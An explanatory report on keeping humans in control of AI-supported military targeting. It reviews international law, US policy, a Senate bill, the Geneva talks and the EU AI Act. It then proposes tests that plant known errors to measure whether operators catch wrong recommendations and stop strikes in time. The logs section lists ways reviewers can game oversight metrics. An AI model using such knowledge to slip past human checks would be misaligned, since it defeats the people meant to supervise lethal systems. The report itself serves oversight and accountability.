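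Tying automatic fire to the fact that justified it would be better still. The system could return to manual as soon as the notice closing the airspace lapses. But the crew would need a working connection to learn that the notice had lapsed, which the Patriot battery in Kuwait largely lacked. If the system switches to manual whenever the connection is lost, an enemy can jam the connection just before firing a missile, but if it stays automatic, it could still fire on an airliner after the airspace reopens.

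The officer at 06:00 can't foresee everything, either. She may think of evacuation flights but not of a hijacked plane or a pilot who has lost his way. Her best protection against events that nobody has listed is to let the system fire at only a few kinds of target, over a small area and for a short time.

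## What law and policy require

Limiting a weapon to a few kinds of target, a small area and a short time also helps an officer obey the law of war. The officer's main obligations come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. Attackers must check a target before they attack it, and stop if it turns out to be the wrong one. Such rules already apply to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), but states have not yet agreed on rules specific to them.

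### Article 57

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods, and they may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties continue after approval. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

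Many states take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A 1996 protocol on mines, which the United States has joined, uses the same definition. In the hypothetical strike on the two-storey building, calling the signals unit would take five of the officer's 12 minutes, so that check was feasible. The same call would not be feasible for an officer who had only 60 seconds to stop a missile launcher from firing. Better tools also raise the standard. If the software can show the phone's 300-metre margin of error in five seconds, an officer who ignores it can hardly argue that she had no time.

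"Becomes apparent" is harder to apply. It doesn't require proof. Suspending an attack is appropriate when an officer has a serious doubt that a second look could resolve, like the officer who sees a man filling jerrycans. But people may notice the facts too late. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train was arriving. The first bomb was already in flight, and the crew had only seconds to see the train. They then attacked the bridge again, and the second bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died.

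A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the attack in 2000. It found too little basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed over whether the crew had been reckless with the second, but they recommended against investigating that one too.

An officer could avoid seeing reasons to stop a strike by switching off the drone feed after approving it. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which counts against doing this deliberately, but it doesn't specify how long she has to keep watching.

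Article 57 also doesn't specify who must call off an attack. Switzerland once held that the article's detailed duties applied only to commanders of battalions and larger units, though it later withdrew that reservation. The United Kingdom accepts the duty to cancel only for people who have the authority and the practical possibility of doing so. On the British reading, the image analyst who recognised the water tankers wouldn't have broken the rule, because she couldn't stop the strike. The duty officer with the abort line wouldn't have broken it either, because he didn't know that he should stop the strike. The people who planned the operation would bear more responsibility, since they left the analyst and the officer unable to talk to each other.

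Article 57 doesn't mention software. Applied to a strike like this one, it implies roughly the following demands.

| Duty | Demand on the operator | Demand on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Open the sources that could show it is civilian | Show the video, the location error and the age of each record before she approves |
| Choose the method with care | Ask whether a later attack or a smaller weapon would spare people | Show protected sites nearby, and when the aircraft could come back |
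| Cancel or suspend | Keep watching, and call a halt if a serious doubt arises | Pass late corrections to her at once and keep a working line to the crew |

The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 57 doesn't bind American forces as treaty law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual nonetheless requires feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. Its 2023 revision also requires attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. An American officer in the invented case would therefore have much the same duties, but under her government's reading of the law.

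### Time pressure of a force's own making

Suppose a headquarters has four reviewers who each work eight hours a day, which gives them enough time for 192 ten-minute checks. The headquarters then tells them to review all 1,000 targets that its new software proposes each day, which leaves less than two minutes for each. If they approve a strike on the wrong building, can the commander argue that a ten-minute check wasn't feasible?

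A commander could argue that feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time. He may not have chosen the software or the number of reviewers, and speed is a military consideration because a quicker strike may save his troops. The committee on the NATO bombing also accepted that commanders and aircrew need some discretion over how they use their resources.

But Article 57 binds those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and it covers the choice of methods. Whoever decided to send 1,000 targets a day to four reviewers had plenty of time to consider that choice. If the resulting rush were an excuse, a force could reduce its legal duties by raising its daily quota. The same committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about potential targets. A system that gives reviewers too little time to evaluate that information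 does not meet this requirement.

No court appears to have settled the question for AI-supported targeting, but governments have touched on it in UN talks on autonomous weapons. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one debate, Singapore's delegate gives the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably couldn't intervene meaningfully. The British delegate points to Article 57's requirement to judge expected effects and military advantage, and warns against focusing on responsibility at a single point in a system's life. Britain did not directly address the commander's excuse, but its approach draws attention to earlier decisions, including how many people will check the output.

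Lack of time seems to be the strongest excuse for limited checking when the enemy sets the pace. A ship's crew can't delay an incoming missile, and a commander can't keep a mobile launcher in place, although he can still decide which launchers his reviewers should check most carefully. If the 1,000 proposed targets are buildings, his staff could check 192 today and leave the other 808 for later. The force might lose some surprise or momentum, which a lawyer would have to weigh, but "we had no time" would be a poor description of the problem.

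Responsibility for the shortage may also lie with people who neither planned nor decided on the attack, such as an official who bought the software three years earlier. Article 36 of the same protocol partly fills this gap by requiring states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could then ask how many recommendations the software will produce and how many people will check them. But it is disputed whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review.

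### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It contains more engineering detail than Article 57, but most of its clauses leave the difficult numbers for others to set.

**Human judgment.** The directive requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require anyone to control the weapon manually or approve each shot. The officer who switched on the air base's defences at 06:00 could have met this requirement by deciding carefully where, when and why to use them.

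**Ending an engagement.** A weapon must complete its engagements within the timeframe and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must break off once it can no longer stay within those limits. The timeframe limits the engagement but doesn't guarantee the operator time to object. An engagement could stay within a ten-minute limit and still leave the operator only five seconds to stop it.

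The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. These personnel might be engineers who examine the training data in a laboratory. An officer reviewing a proposed target needs the records behind that specific target, and this requirement doesn't clearly give her access to them.

**Deactivation.** The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. A clear procedure can still take two minutes, so a force also has to measure how long it takes to stop the system.

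The directive covers weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones that engage only targets a person has selected, but not software that isn't part of a weapon. In the invented strike, a guided bomb that steers itself to the building could count as semi-autonomous, but the program that put the building on the target list probably falls outside the directive. The Maven Smart System probably does too when it gathers data and proposes targets.

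The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt. The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. A law passed in December 2023 requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days. Congress has since also required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

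### The Pentagon's AI principles

Decision-support software falls under the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

The "traceable" requirement mainly concerns the technology, rather than the evidence behind a particular recommendation. Relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of how the AI works and how it was developed, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit. A force could meet this requirement by thoroughly documenting how the truck-recognition model was trained, even if the officer had no link from the two truck labels to the drone video.

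"Governable" means that a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. That would cover a program that suddenly proposes ten times its usual number of targets. It fits less well when software works as designed on bad data. If software ranked the school in Minab as a military site because a database described it as one, the software would have appeared to work normally, so operators would have had no reason to switch it off.

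### The Senate bill on human authority

On 8 June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add to it. The published text records only the bill's referral to the Armed Services Committee, so it has no legal force. Congress has put its recent rules about the directive in the annual defence authorisation acts, and the 2027 act would be an obvious place for parts of this bill.

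| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Appropriate levels | A designated commander has ultimate discretion and is accountable |
| Failure to stay within limits | Terminate, or obtain operator input | Terminate until an operator and commander have evaluated the case |
| Data sources | Relevant personnel can audit and explain them | The same "to the greatest extent possible", for staff with the right clearance |
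| Feedback to operators | System status | System status, including the quality and sufficiency of input data, in real time or nearly so |
| Stopping | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Clear procedures to terminate and disable all functions |

The clause on input data would help most with checking the evidence. In the invented strike, it could show the officer the phone's margin of error and the age of the last image of the yard before she decides. "Sufficiency" is more demanding than "quality", because the software can report that the evidence is insufficient only if somebody has decided how much evidence each type of target needs. The bill leaves that decision to the Pentagon. A green light marked "data sufficient" could mislead the officer as badly as a confidence score of 0.91 if the software treated a ten-year-old database entry as reliable.

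The bill would require every system it covers to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after the engagement. These records could help settle disputes such as the one over Lavender, but they could help the officer check a recommendation only if she could open them before deciding.

The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain who has command authority over the system. In a campaign like the one against Iran, this officer might be a general or admiral. At that campaign's average of about 380 targets a day, a commander who reviewed every strike in a 12-hour day would have less than two minutes for each. The bill also allows a commander to be accountable for a whole class of engagements, which is more practical but again lets the commander approve strikes without inspecting them.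 It would still require the commander's independent review before the system used force against targets that nobody had authorised.

The directive already bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets if the radio link is lost. Another clause of the bill would extend this rule to autonomous weapons. The clause covers individual targets, specific groups and general types of target "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It is unclear whether a drone without a link may choose a particular fuel tank when a person has selected only "fuel tanks" as a type. Read strictly, the clause forbids this because nobody selected that tank. A looser reading would allow it, and the Russian drone that Ukrainian investigators described in Zaporizhzhia might then have complied.

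The bill's design rules, like the directive, apply to weapon systems, including those that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. They would therefore cover a targeting program built into a weapon, but they might not cover a separate program that sends its list of targets to a headquarters.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. According to A News, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

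Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, describes the outcome as an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity.

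The new talks can build on elements that the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted by consensus in September 2026. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), had dealt with timely deactivation, self-destruction, and limits on targets, duration and area. At the final session, delegates argued over a phrase that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy.

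The ICRC argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It didn't ask for constant control of the weapon either. The ICRC had welcomed the draft elements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but at the session it asked for stricter limits. It wanted autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only through its use, and that use may have ended by the time a weapon arrives. Under this proposal, no autonomous weapon could attack the two-storey building, however high its score. The ICRC also wanted a limit on the number of engagements restored to the text.

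It insisted that none of these measures should be optional, while Canada replied that the right ones depend on the context and that states need not apply them all. Under the adopted version, compliance with the law requires control and human judgment, and the text specifies how people exercise them. This is according to a summary by the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The summary gives no minimum time for a person to intervene. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record shortly before the adoption that it didn't read the text as requiring constant direct control or creating new obligations.

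The demands on evidence became weaker during the UN negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. In a debate recorded by the United Nations, one delegation had suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. A force could test this with real operators by asking whether they can tell from the display when a recommendation is wrong.

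A small change of wording two days before the end also matters to operators. The chair explains in that day's United Nations transcript that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft would instead ensure that a system's use and effects "can be understood". An officer who could understand a weapon after a week with its manual may not understand it with 12 minutes left.

The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and the chair stressed that coverage depends on what a system can do. A Patriot battery might therefore be covered even while its crew uses manual mode, but a program that only proposes targets to an officer would not be. Even a binding instrument based on the elements would therefore leave most of the software behind the invented strike to be governed by Article 57 and national policy.

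### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is more explicit about stopping a system. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that human overseers can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

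None of this applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act could require a European police force to have two people confirm a face match, but it would not require the same of an army using similar software to find someone to attack. A defence ministry could still copy the rule into its own procedures. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a side event at the September talks in Geneva compared the EU and South Korean AI laws to consider how human judgment and control could work in practice.

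### Which rules set a standard

| Rule | Whom it binds | Time to check or stop | Evidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | States party to the protocol, while others accept similar duties | No minimum | Everything feasible to verify, with no set level of certainty |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, for weapon systems | The weapon must finish within an intended timeframe, with no minimum for the operator | Left to human judgment |
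| Pentagon AI principles | The Pentagon, for all its AI | Open | Open |
| Senate bill | Nobody yet | Feedback in real time or nearly so, with no minimum for the operator | Sufficient data, with no definition of "sufficient" |
| Geneva elements | Nobody | No minimum in the chair's summary | Use and anticipated effects that people can understand |
| EU AI Act | High-risk civilian systems | A means to stop, with no set time | Two people to confirm a biometric match |

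None of these rules specifies how many seconds a military operator must have. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would do so, but no legislature appears to have adopted it. The additional protocol's rules on evidence go a little further than Article 57 alone. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. The protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough, and Britain applies the rule for people only where substantial doubt remains. Neither the protocol nor Britain's reading of it establishes whether a score of 0.91 is enough to justify bombing a building.

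The numbers are left open with good reason, because a tank crew has half a second to stop a rocket, while planners may have months to study a bunker. Any minimum time the crew could meet would be trivial for the planners. But a force can set numbers for each type of target in its own orders. For a suspected command post in a town, an order might require an officer to open the original video, read the margin of error for the phone's location, and see an image of the site less than an hour old. With good displays, those checks and a written first judgement take about three minutes. Noticing the alert, deciding and sending a stop command add less than half a minute, so the order might require at least four minutes between recommendation and release.

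Commanders would sometimes need to act sooner, and the order could let them if they recorded why the target couldn't wait. An investigator could then check a claim that a launcher was preparing to fire against the drone video. If the stated reason was a backlog of 808 buildings, the investigator could see from the record that the force had created the time pressure itself.

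## Testing whether operators can do it

Even if an order reserves four minutes for checking a target, an officer may not use them well, and her approval doesn't show that she did. On 16 September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, told a hearing in Washington that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, hosted the hearing. Its hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or a university. Beyond such warnings, someone who has to certify a crew needs to measure how often the crew catches wrong recommendations and how often its orders to stop take effect in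 time.

### Why approval rates can't settle the matter

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 of them are correct. One reviewer checks the sources, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct recommendations. A second reviewer rejects 10% of all the recommendations at random, without opening any sources.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations approved | 882 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
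| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Approval rate | 90.2% | 90% |
| Error rate among approved cases | 2.2% | 10% |

A supervisor who saw only the approval rates would think the two men were equally careful. A reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 90%.

Approval rates become slightly more useful when the machine's accuracy changes. If snow cuts accuracy from 90% to 70%, the careful reviewer's approval rate falls to about 75%, while the random reviewer's stays at 90%. A rate that doesn't change in bad weather is a reason to look closer, but only if the supervisor already knows the machine has become less accurate.

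### Planting known errors

A test team can mix recommendations it knows are wrong with real ones and let the crew work at its usual pace. Airport security already uses this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that have fooled people before, and an operator should be able to find each one by opening a source.

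| Planted error | Source that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Water tankers labelled as military trucks | The drone video |
| A phone "at the building" with a 300-metre margin of error | The signals unit's report |
| One intercept that appears in three agencies' reports | The identifier of the original intercept |
| A school recorded as a military site | A recent image |
| A summary that cites a report for something the report doesn't contain | The report itself |

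The team then takes four measurements.

**Time to reach the source.** In the invented strike on the two-storey building, timing starts with the alert at 14:00 and ends when the officer has the relevant seconds of video on screen. The team should report how many checks were completed within the decision window, because an average would hide the slow ones.

A test that counts how many planted errors an officer catches should require her to give a reason for each refusal. Otherwise, an officer who refuses a tenth of the recommendations at random would get credit for catching about a tenth of the errors without reading anything.

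**False halts.** Some of the AI's recommendations in the real cases will also be wrong, so a refusal that looks like a false halt may be correct. A separate group has to recheck every real case the crew rejected, with as much time as it needs.

Some errors should come to light only after the officer has approved the strike, like the man with the jerrycans at 14:08. For this part of the test, the aircrew can fly a dry pass, without dropping a bomb. A stop counts as having taken effect if radar shows the aircraft breaking off before the planned release.

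The last measurement matters because the success rates of the stages multiply. If a crew catches 80% of errors and 90% of its stops arrive in time, it prevents 72% of the wrongful strikes.

Planting errors in a live system is dangerous, as NORAD found in November 1979 when test data caused a false alarm. Every planted case should carry a mark, hidden from operators, that blocks it before it reaches a weapon. A safer method is to replay an earlier day's cases on a separate system, with a crew that hasn't seen them.

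### Tired crews, higher volume and broken links

Testing a rested crew on a quiet day gives little evidence of how it would perform on the first night of a war. The team should repeat the test late in a shift, with more recommendations, and with a radio or database switched off. In this invented example, the team plants 59 errors under each condition.

| Condition | Errors caught | Stops that took effect in time | Wrongful strikes prevented |
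|---|---|---|---|
| Rested crew, usual volume | 56 | 54 | 92% |
| Tenth hour of a shift | 50 | 47 | 80% |
| Twice the usual volume | 41 | 36 | 61% |
| Main radio link cut | 55 | 30 | 51% |

The crew still recognises almost every error when the main link is cut, so more training would help little and it needs a second link instead. If the volume doubles, the crew needs more reviewers or a cap on how many recommendations it accepts. The certifier could approve this crew for eight-hour shifts at the usual volume with both links working, and require the headquarters to slow down when any of those conditions fails.

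She also needs a pass mark, and can set a minimum using the threshold for stopping a strike. If a wrongful strike does 100 times as much harm as losing a justified one, no more than about 1% of the strikes that go ahead should be wrong. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the crew wrongly rejects 2% of good recommendations, the crew has to catch about 91% of the errors and stop those strikes in time, so the careful reviewer, who catches 80%, would fail.

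### How many errors to plant

A poor crew can do well on a test by luck. If a crew misses 5% of errors on average, and each case is independent of the others, the chance that it catches all of 59 planted errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if a crew catches all 59, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 5%. To rule out a miss rate of m this way, the team needs to plant enough errors, n, that (1 − m)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

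| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if the crew catches all | Errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A crew that misses one of 59 errors has shown only that its miss rate is below about 8%. The team has to choose the number of errors and the pass mark before the test, because almost any crew could eventually pass if the team kept adding cases until the score looked good enough.

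The total can also hide a weakness in one kind of error or one reviewer. If the 59 errors are of five kinds, the crew sees about 12 of each. Catching all 12 errors of one kind, such as outdated database entries, rules out only a miss rate above 22% for that kind. If ten reviewers each face six errors, one who misses a fifth of errors on average still has a 26% chance of a perfect score. To assess one kind of error or one reviewer, a certifier needs about 59 errors of that kind or for that reviewer.

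With one planted error in every 20 cases, a test with 59 planted errors requires 1,180 cases. A headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day would get through those in a little over a day, but one reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need about 25 eight-hour shifts.

### What invalidates a test

If a crew knows which day it will be tested, the test measures only how well it works that day. Spreading the planted errors over several weeks avoids this. Commanders can still tell crews that such errors may appear at any time, which is fairer and may keep them alert.

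To check that the test's errors are neither too obvious nor too hard to find, the team can try them on two groups outside the crew. The first group sees only the target entry and should catch hardly any of the errors. If it catches most of them, an operator can pass without opening a source. The second group gets every source and unlimited time, and should catch nearly all of the errors. If it misses half, even a very good operator would fail.

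The test has to present cases at the pace of combat, including its bursts, because a crew that does well with one case every ten minutes may still fail when 30 arrive together. It also has to count how often the crew halts correct recommendations, because a crew can catch every planted error by refusing everything.

Planting too many errors also makes the task easier. In a 2005 experiment with a simulated baggage check, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Planting one error in every 20 recommendations would raise a machine's error rate from 10% to about 15%, which is probably tolerable, but it would raise a 1% error rate to about 6%, making errors six times as common as usual.

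A certificate also goes out of date, because a new version of the model, or the old version in a new place, may make mistakes that the test didn't include. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that, according to Manson's book, the first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. A crew certified in one country should repeat at least part of the test after moving to another.

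### What logs can add in service

Logs cover every case, including those in the busiest hours of a campaign, when nobody has time to run a test. The most basic entry is whether AI was used, because no later comparison is possible without it. Hehir notes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used.

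| Measure | What a supervisor can learn | How a reviewer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether there was time to read anything, and at what hours it ran out | Leave a file open while doing something else |
| Sources opened | Whether reviewers go beyond the summary | Open every file and close it at once |
| Overrides by reviewer | Who accepts far more than colleagues do | Refuse unimportant cases to reach the expected number |
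| Time to stop | Whether orders arrive before the last stop time | Stop the clock when the order goes out |

Comparing reviewers is fair only if the software assigns cases at random. Suppose ten officers each review 200 cases and most of them refuse about 20. If one officer refuses only one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if a supervisor then required everyone to refuse 10%, more reviewers would refuse cases at random, because they could meet the quota without opening a file. Supervisors would do better to use the logs to choose which cases to look at again.

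Oliverio reports that at the September hearing, Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed auditing decisions afterwards. A force could audit a random sample of approvals. In 100 of them, an auditor would expect about two errors from the careful reviewer and ten from the random one, so she could tell them apart without planting anything. At 50 minutes a case, the audit would take 83 hours. The auditor shouldn't know who approved each case, and she should also look at evidence that arrived later, since otherwise she may repeat the reviewer's mistake.

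### Outcome data from Somalia

A certifier would also want to know whether civilians are safer once a force adopts the software. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military strikes, published the analysis on 18 November, and The Intercept ran it that day under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

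The military still classifies how many strikes used Maven, so the analysis compares the two years on either side of December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, Maven reached American special forces at Somalia's Baledogle airbase. Bot Mutiny takes the figures from The Intercept's article, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
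| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. Maven's developers wanted more strikes, since its goals include finding more targets and finding them faster.

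The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so it isn't a clean baseline.

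Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so collection methods may have changed partway through the second period. Airwars estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents where it rates the reporting as fair or US forces have confirmed the deaths. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 deaths for four years alone, so it presumably includes some weaker reports.

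Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. That conclusion is fair, but the figures can't show that Maven increased harm either. According to the article, other factors contributed, and establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reported reply contains no figures.

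If the Pentagon did mark those strikes, an analyst could compare them with other strikes carried out under the same rules. But she would need about 600 strikes in each group, nearly four times as many as the larger group in Somalia, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes that harm civilians.

A tester can learn more from individual cases. Shabibi describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat is right, treating it as hostile was a mistake. A test that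 scored only detections would count this case as a success.

In April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a task force watched live video of people getting in and out of the victims' pickup, and mistook the woman and child for one man. The Pentagon's inquiry described a confused team with some inexperienced members, but found that it had followed standard procedures. The strike falls in the "after" period, so it may be counted against Maven even if the software was not involved. Testers could use such footage to find out whether a crew can tell who is in the pickup.

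Official outcome data have become scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. The command's standard of proof also affects the count, so an official zero can mean that nobody established who was responsible. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* relays an Al Jazeera report about 10 to 12 civilian deaths in November 2025. The command confirmed strikes in the area but found that the evidence didn't make its responsibility more likely than not. It didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths there, over days that also included ground fighting, and couldn't attribute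 each one.

### Who can run the tests

A unit shouldn't mark its own test, because its commander could lose the use of the software if the score is low. The supplier has a similar interest in a high score. Red teams, which look for mistakes in their own side's plans, are better placed to write the planted errors. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm gave them the closely related job of helping to prevent the misidentification of targets, and in 2023 the Army reopened a school to train them.

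The Pentagon has since lost much of this capacity. Its internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes, including eliminating or deeply cutting the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands on civilian harm. The secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for a database on civilian harm due to enter use in October 2025. The centre lost many of its staff and leaders, and one regional or functional command had shed most of its civilian-harm personnel by March 2025.

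Lacking the database would be a particular problem for testers, who could use its standard records of civilian harm to check whether crews that did well on planted errors also made fewer mistakes in combat. Testers also need agreement on what counts as a correct answer. The inspector general found that commands lacked common standards for positively identifying a target, so two commands might grade the same decision differently.

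The Joint Staff disputed several of the findings and maintained that the department still meets its legal duties. The under secretary for policy saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. Some outsiders thought the report was too mild. The former chief of harm assessments at the centre called it a "whitewash" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). The article also says that on the day the report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, which the database could have helped it do. Just Security reports concerns about the inspector general's political independence. It also takes the findings to show that the Pentagon is breaking federal law, while the report concludes only that the department "may not comply" with the policy that the law requires.

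Another candidate is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created to judge major weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Those who remain could still set the rules for a test and inspect the raw results, but they would be too few to observe every crew.

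The test doesn't need many people. If each planted error takes four hours to build and calibrate, 59 of them take 236 hours, about a week's work for six people. The one person reportedly left on CENTCOM's civilian casualty team would need about six weeks, and might have to build new cases after the next software update.
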